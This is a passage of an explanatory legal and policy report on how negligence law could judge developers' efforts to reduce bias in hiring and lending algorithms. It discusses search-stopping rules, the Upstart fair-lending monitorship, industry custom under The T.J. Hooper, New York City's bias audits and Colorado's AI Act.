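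Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that disparate-impact law should change to make employers, lenders and landlords show that they searched reasonably for a less discriminatory model. Developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so comparing the disparities of those versions adds little work. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or the money to build an alternative themselves. Black and colleagues would also expect a company to record why it ended its search.

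Their account of which costs count is close to a negligence standard. A company could not defend a biased model by citing the money it had already spent on it. It would have to make any improvement that paid for itself, follow methods that independent research had shown to work, and spend more where the disparity was worse. Some improvements need no new data. In one study of American tax audits, researchers reduced disparities by training a model to predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated.

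This is a proposal, and the case law on costs is less definite. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify an otherwise unlawful employment practice. But courts have also rejected expensive alternatives, particularly when it was unclear whether they would reduce the disparity. Black and colleagues also accept that a search may find only small improvements, for instance when a model makes few mistakes that could be redistributed.

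The proposal to let the required search depend partly on a company's resources fits negligence law badly, because negligence law generally does not excuse a defendant for being short of money. A small vendor whose screener assesses 100,000 people exposes them to the same harm as a large vendor would.

### How quickly a search stops paying

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn the marginal test into a rule for ending a search. A developer retrains its model repeatedly, with a random element each time, and keeps the version with the smallest disparity. It should stop when the expected improvement from one more version is worth less than the cost of training it:

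**chance of a better version × average improvement if it is better × value of that improvement ≤ cost of one more version**

The first term falls quickly. If every version comes from the same random process, the 11th has one chance in 11 of being the best so far, and the 61st has one in 61. A developer can't know the exact chance for its own search, because its earlier versions may have been unlucky. Hays and colleagues therefore calculate a ceiling on that chance that holds with high probability whenever the developer stops. At 95% confidence, the ceiling after 60 versions is about 11%, much higher than one in 61. A developer using this ceiling would train more versions than it needed, but it could show a court why it stopped.

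They tested the rule on three public datasets about income, employment and mortgages, using three common types of model. Disparities often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst versions, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. After about 60 versions, each new one reduced the disparity by hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several tests the gains became extremely small after fewer than ten. Returns from simple retraining seem to diminish much as they do in the example.

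Reducing the gap by even hundredths of a percentage point may be worthwhile. In the screener example, a reduction of 0.01 points would save four group B applicants a year from wrongful rejection, which is worth $20,000. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models for roughly $165, or about four thousandths of a cent each. A developer with costs close to that should continue well beyond 60 versions. But commercial models usually cost far more to train and check. They also learn from much more data than the 3,000 records used in each of these experiments, which should make the versions more alike, so searching among them would reduce bias less.

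Diminishing returns from one method are only weak evidence that other methods will also achieve little. The health-care tool that predicted costs instead of illness would have stayed biased even after thousands of retrainings, because the developer needed to change what it predicted. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) similarly recommends a "horizontal" search across different families of models, as well as the usual search among versions of one. In the worked example the best fix comes first, but a real developer could spend $400,000 on retraining before it thought of removing the proxy features. A court should therefore check whether the developer tried different kinds of fix.

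### What a search cannot find

By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have data that the developer lacked when building the model, on the people it actually assessed. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that someone with this data can nearly always construct a model that looks better. That model could memorise the right answer for everyone in the developer's original data and select the same proportion of each group among the later applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for anyone new.

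Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical test can identify a less discriminatory model. A court has to decide whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and it should be more suspicious of a complicated model than of a simple one. The court should rely on the data available before release to decide whether a developer was careless. Later data are more useful for deciding which model the developer should use from now on.

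They also measured what a modest search achieves. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew samples of up to 100, and chose the version in each sample with the smallest disparity on one set of data. They then tested that version on another set. They repeated this process 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen version with the average version. Utility is a score that rises with correct selections and falls with wrong ones.

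| Dataset and model | Change in disparity | Change in utility | How often the chosen version was really the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income data, decision tree | −4.5 points | No significant change | 73% |
| Income data, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Income data, random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| German credit data, all models | No significant change | No significant change | Under 2% |

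Both models became fairer, but the random forest also became more useful, while the logistic regression lost some usefulness. The search found nothing reliable on the German dataset because it was much smaller and had little disparity to begin with.

The last column matters in a lawsuit because even a company that searches honestly often passes over a version that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use a rejected version as evidence that the company knew of a better model and refused it. Laufer and colleagues warn that punishing companies for such rejections would penalise them for searching. The evidence is fair if the company's own tests had shown that the rejected version was better, but not if the difference appeared only after release.

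Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Companies might also argue that the task is impossible, but that is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement, because the same researchers prove that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently come as close to the best model as it liked. Real developers have only samples, so the proof does not guarantee that they will get that close.

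For simple models, a developer can sometimes do better than random search. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method for linear lending models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant. Laufer and colleagues describe it as using mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation, with limits on how much an alternative model may wrongly approve or refuse applicants. The method can show that no better model of the same type exists for the data. This is stronger evidence than a long search that found nothing, but it covers only linear models and one dataset.

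### The dispute over Upstart's model

The best-documented commercial search for a less biased model ended in a disagreement about accuracy. Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning and information such as applicants' education to approve and price loans. In 2020, two advocacy groups objected that the education data could disadvantage applicants of colour. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

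In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. It looked for alternatives to the model if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both 2021 and early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90.

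The monitor then tried different combinations of the model's inputs and different training settings. It found what it considered a viable alternative with less disparity for Black applicants. By then Upstart had replaced the model, so the monitor recommended applying the same method to later versions. Black and colleagues note that the work took most of two years, even with Upstart's cooperation, and argue that Upstart could have found an alternative itself, sooner and more cheaply.

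Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test of whether an alternative model was accurate enough. Because any measurement of a model's performance is uncertain, the monitor presumed that an alternative was good enough if its performance fell within the range in which the existing model was likely to perform. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. According to a joint announcement published by Upstart, the company proposed its own alternative and said it could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate those claims.

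In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) admitted that a court might side with Upstart and require equal measured performance. But the firm warned that under that rule, less discriminatory models "may rarely if ever be adopted", and that even elaborate testing could become a formality.

The warning is persuasive, but the monitor's range also has problems. Suppose a model correctly predicts repayment for 80% of 10,000 test loans. Chance could easily move that figure by 0.8 percentage points either way, so an alternative with 79.5% accuracy would qualify. With a million test loans, the range would shrink to 0.08 points and the same alternative would no longer qualify, so a lender with less test data would have to give up more accuracy. A developer could also lose a little accuracy at every update unless the monitor kept comparing new models with the original.

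Neither side's rule measures the lost accuracy in money. If the alternative makes 500 more mistakes a year, at $300 each, the lender loses $150,000. If it also saves 200 creditworthy applicants from refusals that would have cost them $1,000 each, it prevents $200,000 of harm. On those invented figures, the alternative passes the marginal test whether or not it falls within the range. A fuller calculation would include the harm to borrowers who got loans they could not repay because the model was less accurate.

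Other lenders usually settle the question by argument. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described searching for a fairer model said they mainly removed one input at a time and retrained. A few had built thousands of candidates and chosen the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Many firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC", a common measure of how well a model ranks people, "is meaningfully different".

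An interviewee pointed out that a lender might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. If that decline is too small to matter for the lender's finances, the lender will struggle to explain why it would reject a fairer model over a smaller decline.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), which applies American consumer protection law to algorithms, lists three tolerances that lenders use for lost performance. Some lenders accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, and some accept one within the current model's range of uncertainty, as the monitor did. Others accept any alternative that outperforms an earlier version of their model. This last tolerance helps test whether a lender's objection to losing performance is sincere, because the lender was once willing to use a model that performed worse than the alternative.

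### Fairness measures that conflict

Even unlimited money would not remove every disparity. When two groups have different shares of qualified members, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the common fairness measures. For example, Screener 2 from the earlier résumé-screening comparison assesses 100 people from each group, of whom 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. It selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

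Its error rates are equal, but a positive result means different things for the two groups. Of the 52 people it selects from group A, 48 are qualified, or 92%. Of the 31 it selects from group B, only 24 are, or 77%. The general formula is

**share of selected people who are qualified = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)**

where r is the proportion of the group that is qualified, s is the proportion of qualified people selected and f is the proportion of unqualified people selected. If s and f are the same for both groups but r is different, the result must differ too, unless the screener never selects anyone unqualified.

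Equalizing one measure therefore makes another unequal. To raise group B's figure to 92% while selecting the same 24 qualified people, the developer would have to cut the number of unqualified people selected from seven to two. The screener would then select 3% of unqualified applicants in group B and 10% in group A. Equal selection rates would be even harder to achieve, because the screener would have to select 21 more people from group B, and only six of those it rejected are qualified.

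A defendant could exaggerate this conflict. A perfect screener would select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, and closing that gap would take at least 30 mistakes. A screener with equal selection rates can therefore be right about at most 170 of the 200 people, or 85%. Screener 2 is right 85.5% of the time, so it cannot equalise selection rates without losing a little accuracy. A screener that is right 75% of the time is well below the limit and could, in principle, equalise them without losing any. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and find that the limit seldom matters at the accuracy real models achieve. But the proof shows only that a fairer set of decisions exists, and a developer may be unable to train a model that makes them.

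Because of this conflict, a disparity on one measure does not prove that a developer was negligent in stopping when it did. The developer may have accepted that disparity to reduce a worse one. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms make such choices easier to examine because they quantify the trade-off and force someone to choose. In one hypothetical, a property company trains a hiring model to predict first-year sales, which disadvantages women. Predicting sales over two years would remove the disparity and hardly affect total sales. A company that had never compared the two targets would struggle to defend using first-year sales.

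### Side effects in language models

Language models are harder to correct because they do so many things. A fix may work in one test and fail in another, or create a bias somewhere else. Earlier research had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove its bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested commercial and open models on hiring decisions and found that this fix failed when they added realistic details, such as a description of a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

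They then tried a more direct method. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them as the models ran. The remaining differences were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models performed about as well as before. The correction was developed on a simple artificial dataset but also worked in the realistic hiring tests. Employers that rent a model usually cannot apply this fix themselves.

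*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four techniques on ten models, each time targeting one kind of bias, such as racial, religious or gender bias. The techniques sometimes reduced the targeted bias but often increased another kind or made the model's answers less coherent. The tests measured the models' preference for stereotyped text, which may not predict how they would treat job applicants.

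A correction can also go too far, as the hiring audits described earlier suggest, and side effects like these can change the result of the marginal test. In the screener example, retraining is worth $100,000 more than it costs. It would no longer be worthwhile if it also caused more than 20 wrongful rejections in other groups, or if less than 80% of the improvement measured in testing appeared among real applicants. A developer should therefore test a correction on all the groups it could affect, under realistic conditions, before deciding that the correction is worth its cost or that the work is finished.

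### Comparing stopping rules

The rules that courts, regulators and companies might use would stop the screener's developer at different points.

| Rule | Where the developer would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Before round one | Leaves out cheap fixes |
| Upstart monitor's 0.90 ratio | Before round one | Leaves out cheap fixes |
| Gap no longer statistically significant | After round two | Ignores the cost of a fix and the harm of a rejection |
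| Total benefit exceeds total cost | After round three | Hides a wasteful step |
| Marginal test | After round two | Needs a value for each rejection |

The screener's ratio is exactly 0.90, so the monitor's search would narrowly miss it too. Ratios are easy to calculate and useful for choosing which models to examine first, but they are poor evidence that a developer has done enough.

A statistical significance rule gives the same answer as the marginal test here, but only by coincidence. If the retraining cost $4 million, the developer would still have to do it under the significance rule. If the model were choosing patients for cancer treatment, the developer could stop under the same rule while a gap too small to detect was still causing deaths. The marginal test can account for both the cost of retraining and the severity of the harm.

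The marginal test is harder to apply, and a developer that supplies its own estimates has an interest in making further work look expensive. Hays and colleagues suggest a partial check. An expert can use the point at which a company ended its search to calculate the most that the company could have been willing to pay for a further reduction in disparity. A court could then compare that figure with the harm to applicants. For example, if a developer refused to train another model for $1,000 when it expected to prevent four wrongful rejections, it valued preventing each rejection at less than $250.

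### When mitigation becomes cheaper

The point at which a developer can reasonably stop reducing bias may change when costs change. Collecting new data fails the test at $900,000 but would pass below $150,000. If the price halved every year, that would take three years. The developer would then have to do work it had reasonably refused before, even though the bias and the applicants were the same.

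Computing is only part of the cost of reducing bias. Black and colleagues expect expensive methods to become affordable even for companies with few resources, and adding a disparity measure to a model's automatic tuning is already nearly free. But interviewing applicants, checking labels and measuring later job performance still take people's time. Cheaper computing will therefore help companies search for better versions of a model before it makes good data affordable.

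Assessing more applicants lowers the cost per rejection prevented, just as cheaper data would. If the screener assessed 600,000 applicants a year instead of 100,000, and the new data still cost $900,000, the third round would prevent 180 rejections and break even. The developer of a widely used model should therefore do more to reduce bias than the developer of a niche product with the same flaw.

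A court should assess the cost of further bias reduction as it stood when the developer made its decision. If an expert witness finds a fairer model in an afternoon using tools that did not exist when the developer released its own, that does not show the developer was careless. The developer's position is weaker if it kept selling the model after those tools became available. Each major update is a natural time to repeat the calculation, since the developer will be retraining and testing the model anyway.

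## What does industry custom prove?

A developer accused of doing too little about bias will often reply that its competitors did no more. Courts admit evidence of industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade ordinarily do, but they do not treat it as conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, another of Judge Learned Hand's decisions about barges, written fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*.

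In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather around midnight. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. Four other tows had stopped at the breakwater, at least three of them after receiving a forecast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the only radios on the two tugs were the masters' own sets, which did not work.

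In *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand agreed that only one line did so but still held the owner liable. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. A radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and warned of dangers that a master could not learn about any other way. Strictly, the court found the tugs unseaworthy, but later courts have applied the reasoning to negligence generally.

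Hand's famous remark went further than the case required, because he found no custom. Some tugs had radios and others did not. The trial judge, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), had thought the use of radios almost universal, but Hand counted only the sets that owners supplied, and most tug companies left the matter to their crews. A court could have the same difficulty deciding whether bias testing is customary if engineers at many companies run tests on their own initiative but few companies require them.

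Under the Third Restatement, following industry custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a glass shower door shattered and badly cut a New York tenant. He showed that landlords had been replacing such glass with safer materials for years, and the state's highest court held that a jury could find his landlord negligent for not doing so. Other landlords' practice was evidence that the danger was known and the remedy affordable.

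Comparing a model's results between groups is a similarly available precaution. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists Aequitas, a free auditing tool that checks disparities against chosen thresholds, among the established methods. But a test, like a radio, prevents harm only if someone acts on the information it provides. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening forecast. A plaintiff harmed by a biased model would need similar evidence that the missing test would have revealed the bias and that the developer could have corrected it.

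### When a profession sets its own standard

In a malpractice case against a doctor or lawyer, unlike an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs and may not ask whether those customs are reasonable. A profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would, so *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) rejects the common belief that this "customary care" standard is simply stricter. The plaintiff usually needs an expert to establish the custom, and a defendant who followed a recognised minority school of thought meets the standard.

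Judges have occasionally overridden medical custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), ophthalmologists had not tested a young woman for glaucoma, because the disease affects only about one in 25,000 people under forty and the profession did not routinely test them. She lost much of her sight. Washington's Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and found the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed *Helling*, but it would be useful to a plaintiff suing a developer that claimed professional status and had skipped an inexpensive bias test.

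Choi would defer to an occupation's customs only when its members have to rely on judgment because the science is unsettled, competent work still often ends badly, and society needs the service anyway. He thinks conventional software development meets these conditions but AI development is a less clear case.

The difference comes partly from testing. Programmers write each line of a conventional program for a purpose, but the program can fail at any point, and nobody can test every path through it. A neural network approximates a pattern in data. Its developer can hold back some examples, run the finished model on them and count the errors, which gives a court more objective evidence of care. Choi still thinks the work requires a lot of judgment, because developers choose many of a network's settings by trial and error, and models often perform worse in use than in tests. He also accepts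 that even competent developers will release models that cause harm.

Choi is most doubtful that society needs the service. He compares AI in 2024 to early aviation. Judges could see the promise of air travel, but the law still classed it as an ultrahazardous activity and made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault. He therefore favoured strict liability for AI in the short term. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply the malpractice standard to matters of contested judgment, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline. In his essay on negligence later that year, Choi was more sympathetic to developers and suggested that customary care was arguably the better fit while practices were changing so quickly.

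The aviation analogy is a poor guide to hiring tools. Strict liability for dangerous activities mainly covers physical harm, so it would help a misdiagnosed patient more than a rejected job applicant. Employers can also still read résumés themselves, so hiring tools are not indispensable, even though they are now common. Choi himself asks whether AI services are vital or "merely profitable".

His longer-term scheme is more useful because it can apply different standards to different parts of the same job. Competent people disagree about whether a screener should equalise selection rates or error rates, and a malpractice standard would protect a developer that had a recognised reason for choosing either. Calculating those rates for each group takes only arithmetic once the data exist, so ordinary care should govern a failure to do it, even if most developers fail to do it too. No known decision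 has held AI developers to a malpractice standard, so ordinary care is the likely starting point for both the choice of measure and the calculation.

### Current practice in bias testing

In 2025, the closest thing to a shared bias test for general-purpose models was BBQ, a set of about 58,000 questions that researchers at New York University built. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. When the text doesn't include the answer, the model should respond that there isn't enough information. Other versions include the answer, which may contradict the stereotype about older people. The questions cover nine traits, including age, disability, race and religion, as well as two combinations of traits.

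Developers describe a new model's tests and risks in a system card. The 2025 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave BBQ results but stated no minimum score for release. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, also from 2025, listed changes in content-safety scores since the previous model, without separate results for demographic groups. All three companies have since released newer models, and a court would have to look at industry practice when the model in dispute came out.

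A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a model is safe to use for hiring, because a model may refuse to guess which of two strangers struggled with a phone and still give Black men's résumés lower scores. Outside researchers have tested models on decisions more than developers have. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, prominent audits have focused on high-stakes settings such as hiring and child protection, but stereotyping also occurs in everyday requests.

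Hiring vendors and lenders usually measure outcomes directly. The table sets out the main differences.

| Firms | Typical published or reported test | Groups | Threshold | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models, 2025 | Questions that invite stereotypes, if any | Nine traits and two combinations | None published | Scores and rankings in real decisions |
| Hiring vendors | Selection or scoring rates | Race, sex and their combinations | Often 0.8, as a guideline | Age, disability and error rates |
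| Lenders | Approval rates and a search for alternatives | Mainly race and sex | Varies; 0.90 in the Upstart review | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

A plaintiff could use the table to argue that a general-purpose developer that markets its model for hiring should adopt the hiring vendors' tests. The developer has no applicants of its own to count, but it could test the model with fictitious résumés, as outside researchers have.

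### Standards that prescribe a process

Published standards can be evidence of good practice where custom is unclear. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Its recommendations include evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. Choi points out that the framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and that NIST acknowledges in it that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure many of the risks.

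ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. A company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own procedures and keep improving them. Outside auditors can certify that it does so. IEEE 7003, from the engineering association IEEE, deals specifically with algorithmic bias. To follow it, developers must identify the people a system may affect, check whether the data represent them, and keep a "bias profile" of their decisions and reasons.

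None of these documents sets a maximum disparity. The developer of the screener in the earlier example could follow all three, measure the 1-point gap, record its decision to accept it, and release the model. Its records would be good evidence of an orderly process, but they would also prove that it knew about 400 wrongful rejections a year and had declined to spend $150,000 to prevent most of them.

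Choi expects compliance with a standard to be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care, leaving aside any credit a statute gives for compliance. A standard is much more useful to a plaintiff when the developer skipped a basic step, such as deciding who was responsible for testing the model, than when the dispute is over how small a disparity should have been, which the standard doesn't specify.

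### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the largest public record of bias testing by hiring vendors and employers. *Auditing Work* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

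The audit reports an impact ratio, the same figure the four-fifths rule uses, for each race, each sex and each combination of the two. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It does not require an employer that finds a disparity to act on it, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. The rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

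For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can underestimate bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them come from group A, group B's interview rate is one-ninth of group A's. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits and had to use the measure they were criticising.

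Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, or about 5% and 3%. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that considers its recruiters the real decision-makers can decide for itself that it is exempt, and an outsider cannot easily check.

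For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and none of these low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. This is compatible with the seemingly more reassuring finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios and a small proportion of low ones can affect a large proportion of audits.

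Even these results may not describe the employer that posted them. An auditor may pool data from several employers, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue tools. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some of those, the tool's scores were replaced with randomly generated numbers, so the results couldn't show whether the tool was biased.

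Missing information is a more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, for a ratio of 0.90, but 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be

**45 ÷ (100 + 50) = 30%**

and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that all the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

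The latest official review found that the city was doing little to check any of this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department.

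DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. DCWP may enforce the law more strictly under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission who became its commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff than his predecessor and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

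An employer sued for negligence could cite the small number of published audits as evidence that careful employers do not usually commission them. *The T.J. Hooper* is strong authority against this argument, because Hand thought that "when some have thought a device necessary" a court could conclude that the others were too slack. The 31 organisations that posted audits are evidence that the precaution is practical. A New York employer would also have to explain why it followed firms that may have been ignoring a legal requirement. Commissioning an audit is a weaker defence than employers might hope, because many of the published audits used data on other employers' applicants.

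### Choosing the comparison group

The Restatement compares a defendant with others "in like circumstances", but the parties can dispute who those others are. A small vendor of hiring software would rather be compared with other small vendors than with OpenAI, while a plaintiff might choose whichever group tests most thoroughly. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand limited his comparison to tugs pulling long strings of heavy barges, because they could hardly manoeuvre and needed more warning of bad weather than other vessels. A court that followed him would group AI companies more by the danger their models create and their ability to reduce it than by their size.

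On that approach, a vendor of résumé screeners belongs in the same group as other vendors of résumé screeners, however few staff it has. If it builds its screener on a model rented from a frontier laboratory (one of the companies developing the most advanced models), it cannot retrain the model, but it can send the model test résumés, change its instructions, or rent a different model. A court should compare it with other firms that build on rented models and look at how they use those options. The laboratory's BBQ results would not replace the vendor's own testing, since the laboratory never tested the vendor's product.

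Frontier laboratories are harder to judge by custom because there are so few of them. When only three or four companies do comparable work, one company's decision to drop a test can change the custom for all of them. A laboratory may also know more than its rivals. The Restatement treats superior knowledge as one of the circumstances in judging reasonable care, so a laboratory that failed to use a better internal test for bias could not excuse itself by pointing out that nobody else had one.

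Legally, custom is what firms do, whether or not they publish it, so companies don't lower the custom by publishing little. A plaintiff can try to obtain evidence of it through witnesses and documents. But secrecy makes it harder for her to prove that the defendant fell below the custom, particularly if companies can claim privilege over their tests, as Workday did. Secrecy also makes it harder for a defendant to show that it met the custom, because it needs evidence of what other developers do, and competitors may be unwilling to supply it.

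### Should courts defer to custom?

The best argument for deference is that developers know more about building models than jurors do. Jurors see a case only after something has gone wrong, and Jaeger's experiments suggest that many would blame a defendant for refusing even a wasteful precaution. Deference would also let a company check its practices against its competitors' before it releases a model, instead of having to guess what a jury will think several years later. Choi adds that a standard of customary care would give different approaches room to develop. Experts would have to describe their industry's practices under oath, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable ones. He suggests listing unacceptable practices for AI, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

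One problem with deferring to custom is that the experts would come from the industry whose conduct is in question. Choi acknowledges the old complaint that a "conspiracy of silence" among professionals can protect bad ones. There may also be no custom to defer to. In the published evidence on general-purpose models, companies report different things, and the New York audits vary widely, with some containing no real data.

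A further objection is that custom may not reflect the interests of the people a tool evaluates. The law professor Richard Epstein has argued that courts should respect customs that develop between parties who deal with each other, because customers who want more safety can demand it and pay for it. But a hiring vendor's customers are employers, who may demand a tool that passes the four-fifths rule because that reduces their own legal risk. They have less reason to pay for equal error rates, since they usually don't find out when the tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. Applicants would value equal error rates most, but they have no say in the contract.

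The owner of the lost barges had a towing contract with the tugs' owner and could have insisted on working radios before the voyage. Hand still overrode the custom. A court has less reason to defer to a custom that vendors and employers have settled between themselves when it harms an applicant who had no chance to negotiate.

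## How have lawmakers and regulators worded the duty?

Legislatures and regulators can decide in advance some of what negligence law leaves to a jury. In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a law requiring companies to use reasonable care against bias in a wide range of AI systems. The state repealed the requirement two years later, before it took effect. Other authorities have required "reasonable efforts", listed the precautions a company failed to take, or made a company's record of bias testing relevant in court.

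### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The word "impact" extended the duty to unintentional bias, while "unlawful" suggests that the bias also had to violate another law. The duty applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

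The developer's duty covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of its system, a limit that did not apply to the deployer's duty. Under negligence law, a developer may also have to guard against a foreseeable use that its contract forbids.

Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act. In an enforcement case, the court would presume a company had used reasonable care if it had met the Act's more specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had made. Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had used, how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

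Deployers had to run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of their size and a recognised standard, such as the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. They had to assess each system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. They also had to explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal.

The presumption was rebuttable. Suppose the developer of the screener in the earlier example had completed all its documents, recorded the 1-point gap and left the proxy features in. It would have had the presumption in its favour, but the attorney general could have argued that a $150,000 fix would have prevented $1.2 million of harm. The Act set no maximum disparity, and no court had to decide how much evidence would overcome the presumption.

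Governor Jared Polis signed the Act reluctantly. According to Health Law Advisor's *Colorado SB 24-205*, he complained that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". American law has prohibited some unintentional discrimination since *Griggs*, so the Act was less of a departure than he suggested. A biased result alone also would not have violated the duty of care, because the attorney general would have had to show that the company was careless.

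Businesses had a more practical objection, the cost of the assessments and paperwork. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026 while the governor and the attorney general pressed for changes, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The AI company xAI then sued to block the Act. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it, with only one senator voting against the final version (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

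### What replaced it

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers much the same kinds of decision but imposes no general duty to prevent discrimination. The table compares the two laws.

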